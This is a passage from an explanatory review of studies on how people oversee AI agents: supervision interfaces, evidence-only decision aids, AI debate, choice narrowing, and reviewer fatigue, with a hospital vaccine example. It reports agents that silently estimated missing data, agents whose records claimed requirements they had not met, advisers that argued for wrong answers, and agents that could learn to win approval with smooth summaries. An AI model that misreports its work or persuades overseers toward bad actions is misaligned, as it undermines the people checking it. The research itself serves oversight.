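In the first, participants supervised the agent while it worked. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated the price of a youth ticket that it couldn't find. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer.

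In the second study, participants judged finished work using one of three summaries: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text linking each statement to evidence, or a specification listing the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

| Summary | Accuracy when the agent was wrong | Accuracy when the agent was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
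| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the differences. The participants' comments are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible outline can hide a step that the agent carried out badly, and an argument graph could mislead a pharmacist in the same way. For example, "check for room, pack the boxes, send the van" is a good procedure even if the person who checked for room called the wrong hospital.

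For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the agent's full record, with links from each requirement to the evidence. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the original one. Half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy rose from 72.9% (35 of 48 judgments) with the original interface to 77.1% (37 of 48) with the new one. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the improvement came from accepting two more of the correct answers.

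With the new interface, participants caught errors faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6 and higher than the 4.2 they averaged when they caught one. With only 12 participants, these estimates are imprecise. The speed advantage could be due to chance, and a larger study might find a real difference in accuracy.

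The green ticks beside the requirements may explain part of the false confidence. The researchers prepared the checklists by hand and ticked a requirement whenever the agent claimed in its record to have met it, even if it hadn't. A planner that draws its own argument graph would have the same problem, because a supporting claim looks the same whether or not anyone has confirmed it.

Participants also had trouble judging what the agent had left out. They could check whether a stated fact was correct, but one reported having to trust that the agent had searched completely. Another wanted to see several options side by side, because users might not know what else was available. Many liked the list of assumptions, which at least showed where the agent could have chosen differently.

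### Evidence without a recommendation

In 2023, Miller proposed evaluative AI, in which decision aids show the evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) tested this idea by having people judge whether a house's price was low, medium or high. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it, another saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw evidence about all three price levels. A pharmacist would be in the third group's position if the planner showed her the arguments about moving, repairing and waiting but not the final scores.

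*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared the two approaches in a study of 290 people in Britain. Participants looked at sets of 16 words, some of them misleading, and judged whether a given theme was present. They did ten puzzles with feedback and ten without. The AI's outputs were right 70% of the time. Some participants had no AI help, while others saw a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, a recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations, or the tools and evidence without a recommendation.

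Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. Participants without AI were strict, with an estimated criterion of 1.16. The table shows how much each kind of help changed the criterion.

| Help | Change in criterion |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with exploration tools | −0.21 |
| Evidence without a recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

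All three kinds of recommendation led people to accept a theme on less evidence, and the estimated shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but the amount of evidence they required was no more stable. The shift isn't necessarily harmful, because the unaided participants were so strict that more leniency would have helped them find themes they were missing. In a hospital, though, someone should decide how much evidence a pharmacist needs before she moves the vaccines, and the screen layout shouldn't change that requirement without anyone noticing.

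People also took longer to decide without a recommendation. Those who explored the evidence by themselves took 48.5 seconds per decision on average, compared with 28.9 for those who received only a recommendation. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports an experiment in which people had to request the evidence for and against each option. They made little use of it, and their decisions didn't improve significantly. If the pharmacist has to click to see the objections to moving, she may never read them.

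### Hearing both sides

If reviewers don't look for the other side, a second system can present it. Two experiments compared debates between AI systems to advice from a single AI that argued for an assigned answer, whether or not it was true.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged factual claims about the disease over 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single AI adviser. The AI systems could cite reference sources, and participants could ask them questions. Sessions lasted about 11 minutes.

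In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people across five experimental conditions. The topics were little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. In the basic debate condition, each judge read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three short turns per side, and chose between a true statement and a false one.

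| Experiment | Format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate improved judgments in both experiments, and the single adviser didn't. But the 16-point gain in the second experiment probably overstates the advantage of debate, because the people who read debates happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing and had more room to improve. Afterwards they were about nine points more accurate than the people with a single adviser. The percentages imply groups of 92 and 80, and a nine-point gap between groups of that size could easily be chance. The first experiment is better evidence because it has more sessions and its groups started out about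 equally accurate.

Rahman and colleagues' results for the single adviser show how risky it is to let a planner argue for its own choice. Judges who started with the wrong answer switched 75% of the time when the adviser argued for the right one, but judges who started with the right answer still switched 51% of the time when the adviser argued for the wrong one. Debate protected judges with mainstream views better. They went from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with one adviser. Among sceptics, debate's final advantage was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

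Debate also made confidence more informative. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after sessions with a single adviser. The second score is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always reporting 50% confidence. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, judges who read a debate were right 61% of the time overall and 75% of the time when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100, which happened in about a quarter of judgments. A hospital could act on confident verdicts and send the others for further review, although one confident verdict in four would still be wrong.

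Whether debate helps also depends on whether the debaters have information that the judge lacks. According to Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work, debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When the debaters and the judge had the same information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. A planner has often read records that the pharmacist hasn't, so debate may help her. When Carro and colleagues tested AI models as judges, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. A hospital therefore can't assume that a small model would be a good substitute for the pharmacist.

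Several judges did better than one. When Carro and colleagues combined judges' verdicts after the debate and gave more weight to the confident ones, group accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. Groups that discussed the debate after reading it did not become more accurate, scoring 63% before the discussion and 62% after. Two pharmacists should therefore write down their verdicts before they discuss them.

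In both experiments, the right answer was always one of the two offered, so the results don't show whether debate helps people notice a missing alternative.

### Designs that don't depend on persuasion

Another approach is to change the choice that the reviewer has to make. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, let an AI agent remove poor actions and left the rest to a person. In their game, a wildfire spreads over a grid of 100 squares, and at each step the player chooses one burning square to put out. The agent gives each possible choice a score, which the program rescales so that the worst is 0 and the best is 1. Apart from a small random adjustment, the player can choose only actions within a distance *ε* of the best:

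score of the action ≥ 1 − *ε*

At *ε* = 0 the player has no choice, and at *ε* = 1 she can choose anything. Straitouri and colleagues had 1,600 people play 16,000 games with different values of *ε*, and scored them on a measure based on how many squares caught fire. Players did best at around *ε* = 0.1, where they scored 29.65% better than people without help and 2.31% better than the agent playing alone. Most of the improvement therefore came from the agent, but the players still improved on its play without anyone having to persuade them of anything.

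The method needs a complete list of actions and enough repeated decisions to find a good value of *ε*. Without them, it could go wrong in the vaccine example, where the original table gave moving 60 points, repair 51 and waiting 30. Rescaled, these scores become 1, 0.7 and 0. With *ε* at 0.1, the program would allow only moving, so a pharmacist who knew about the ice boxes couldn't choose repair. The wildfire game had no hidden options, since every burning square was visible. A hospital that narrows choices should at least let the pharmacist add an action and have the planner score it.

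Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose a procedure in which a person and an AI system each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that is the decision, and if they don't, a second person decides. Berger and colleagues simulated this procedure with existing data from ten experiments, which contained more than 41,000 human judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. On average, the procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice and letting them decide.

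The advantage comes from cases where the person and the AI disagree. When the AI was right, people who saw its advice adopted it over their own view only 34% of the time, whereas an independent second person sided with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice rejected it 80% of the time, but the second person did so only 47% of the time. The procedure was therefore about 10 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and about 12 points less accurate when it was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. If these averages held elsewhere, the procedure would lose its advantage if the AI were right less than about 53% of the time.

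Explanations didn't change the picture much. Berger and colleagues compared the procedure with 16 versions of advice that came with explanations, and it did better in 11, about as well in two and worse in three. All three came from a task in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews. Unaided, they were right only 51% of the time, so the second person was almost tossing a coin. A simple formula shows why this matters. If people are right with probability *p* and the AI with probability *q*, and their errors are independent, the procedure's accuracy is:

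*pq* + *p*(1 − *q*)*p* + (1 − *p*)*qp*

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the person is right, and where only the AI is right. If the person's accuracy *p* is 0.7 and the AI's accuracy *q* is 0.8, the combined accuracy is about 83%, better than either alone. If *p* is 0.51 and *q* is 0.87, it is about 70%, much worse than the AI alone.

The procedure needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. It also misses any mistake that the first person and the AI share, which happens in roughly one case in ten, based on the reported figures. These tasks had two possible answers, so a hospital would have to adapt the procedure for choices among several plans. It could ask the pharmacist to write down her preferred action before she sees the planner's, because she may only check the options in the planner's graph if she reads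 it first. If she writes "repair, with the stock in the ice boxes", the disagreement alerts a colleague to the missing alternative.

### Can reviewers keep up?

All these methods depend on the reviewer having time and paying attention. Participants using Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' new interface took 221 seconds per answer. At that rate, a pharmacist would need more than six hours to review 100 recommendations.

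Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem gets worse over time. Agents produce plans, reasoning and requests for approval faster than people can read them, so users begin to approve without looking. People who no longer do the work themselves also lose the skills they need to notice mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare times it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may train agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour agents that write smooth summaries.

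Mitchell and colleagues consider several replies, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as quickly as agents are changing. The evidence can't settle this yet, because much of what they cite is self-reports or studies of simpler tools, and the experiments described here lasted minutes or hours, while skills would fade, or people would learn, over months.

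Better explanations and records may not solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues consider them necessary but point out that a tired reviewer may not read them. The third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues supports this caution. A better interface made reviewers faster and more confident, but they apparently caught no more errors.

A third reply is that well-aligned agents won't need close supervision. Mitchell and colleagues object that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that people with conflicting needs would still disagree about what an agent should do. A hospital could accept both objections and still let an agent take some actions, such as reordering gloves, without approval. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend setting limits within which an agent may act alone, so that people can save their attention for decisions that need it.

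They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. The hospital might add a few flawed recommendations to the pharmacist's queue each month, and step in before anyone acts on them. A few tests give only a rough estimate of how many errors a reviewer misses. Even a reviewer who catches all ten planted errors could be missing up to about 26% of similar errors, at 95% confidence. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and managers could misuse the results. A missed error should lead to a break, more training, or fewer recommendations per shift.

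### The missing experiment

None of these experiments tested whether people could find the flaws in a complete argument graph for an action and its alternatives. The following design would test this.

The participants should be people who make these decisions at work, such as hospital pharmacists. For each of several decisions, the researchers would prepare one sound graph and five versions with one flaw each: a false premise, a bad inference, a wrong weight, a missing argument or a missing alternative. Each flaw must be serious enough to make the recommended action wrong. Each participant would see only one version of each decision, with a few pages of background on the hospital. For the version with a missing alternative, the background would mention the half-empty refrigerator in the laboratory, but the graph would omit it.

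One group would receive the graph and a second would receive the same claims in ordinary prose, so that any difference between them comes from the format. A third group would receive only the background and choose an action unaided. This group is needed to test whether the graph makes people overlook the missing alternative. If 60% of unaided pharmacists think of the laboratory refrigerator but only 30% do so with the graph, the graph has drawn their attention away from it. A fourth group could write down an action before seeing the graph, to test whether doing so prevents this effect.

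Researchers would record each participant's verdict, time and confidence. They would also ask anyone who rejects a recommendation to identify the flaw, because a participant could reject the move out of distrust of couriers without noticing the missing refrigerator. They should keep the results for the five flaws separate, since a graph might make bad inferences easier to see and missing alternatives harder to see. The study would need about 170 people per group for a given flaw to detect an increase from 50% to 65% in the share who find it. If each person reviews several graphs, it would need more than 170 judgments per group for that flaw.

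If half the graphs are flawed, participants will search harder for flaws than they would at work, where perhaps one recommendation in 50 is wrong. One part of the experiment should therefore run for several weeks with few flawed graphs. Another part should use graphs from a planner that researchers have rewarded for getting bad actions approved, because the flaws in those graphs may be harder to find than flaws the researchers insert themselves.
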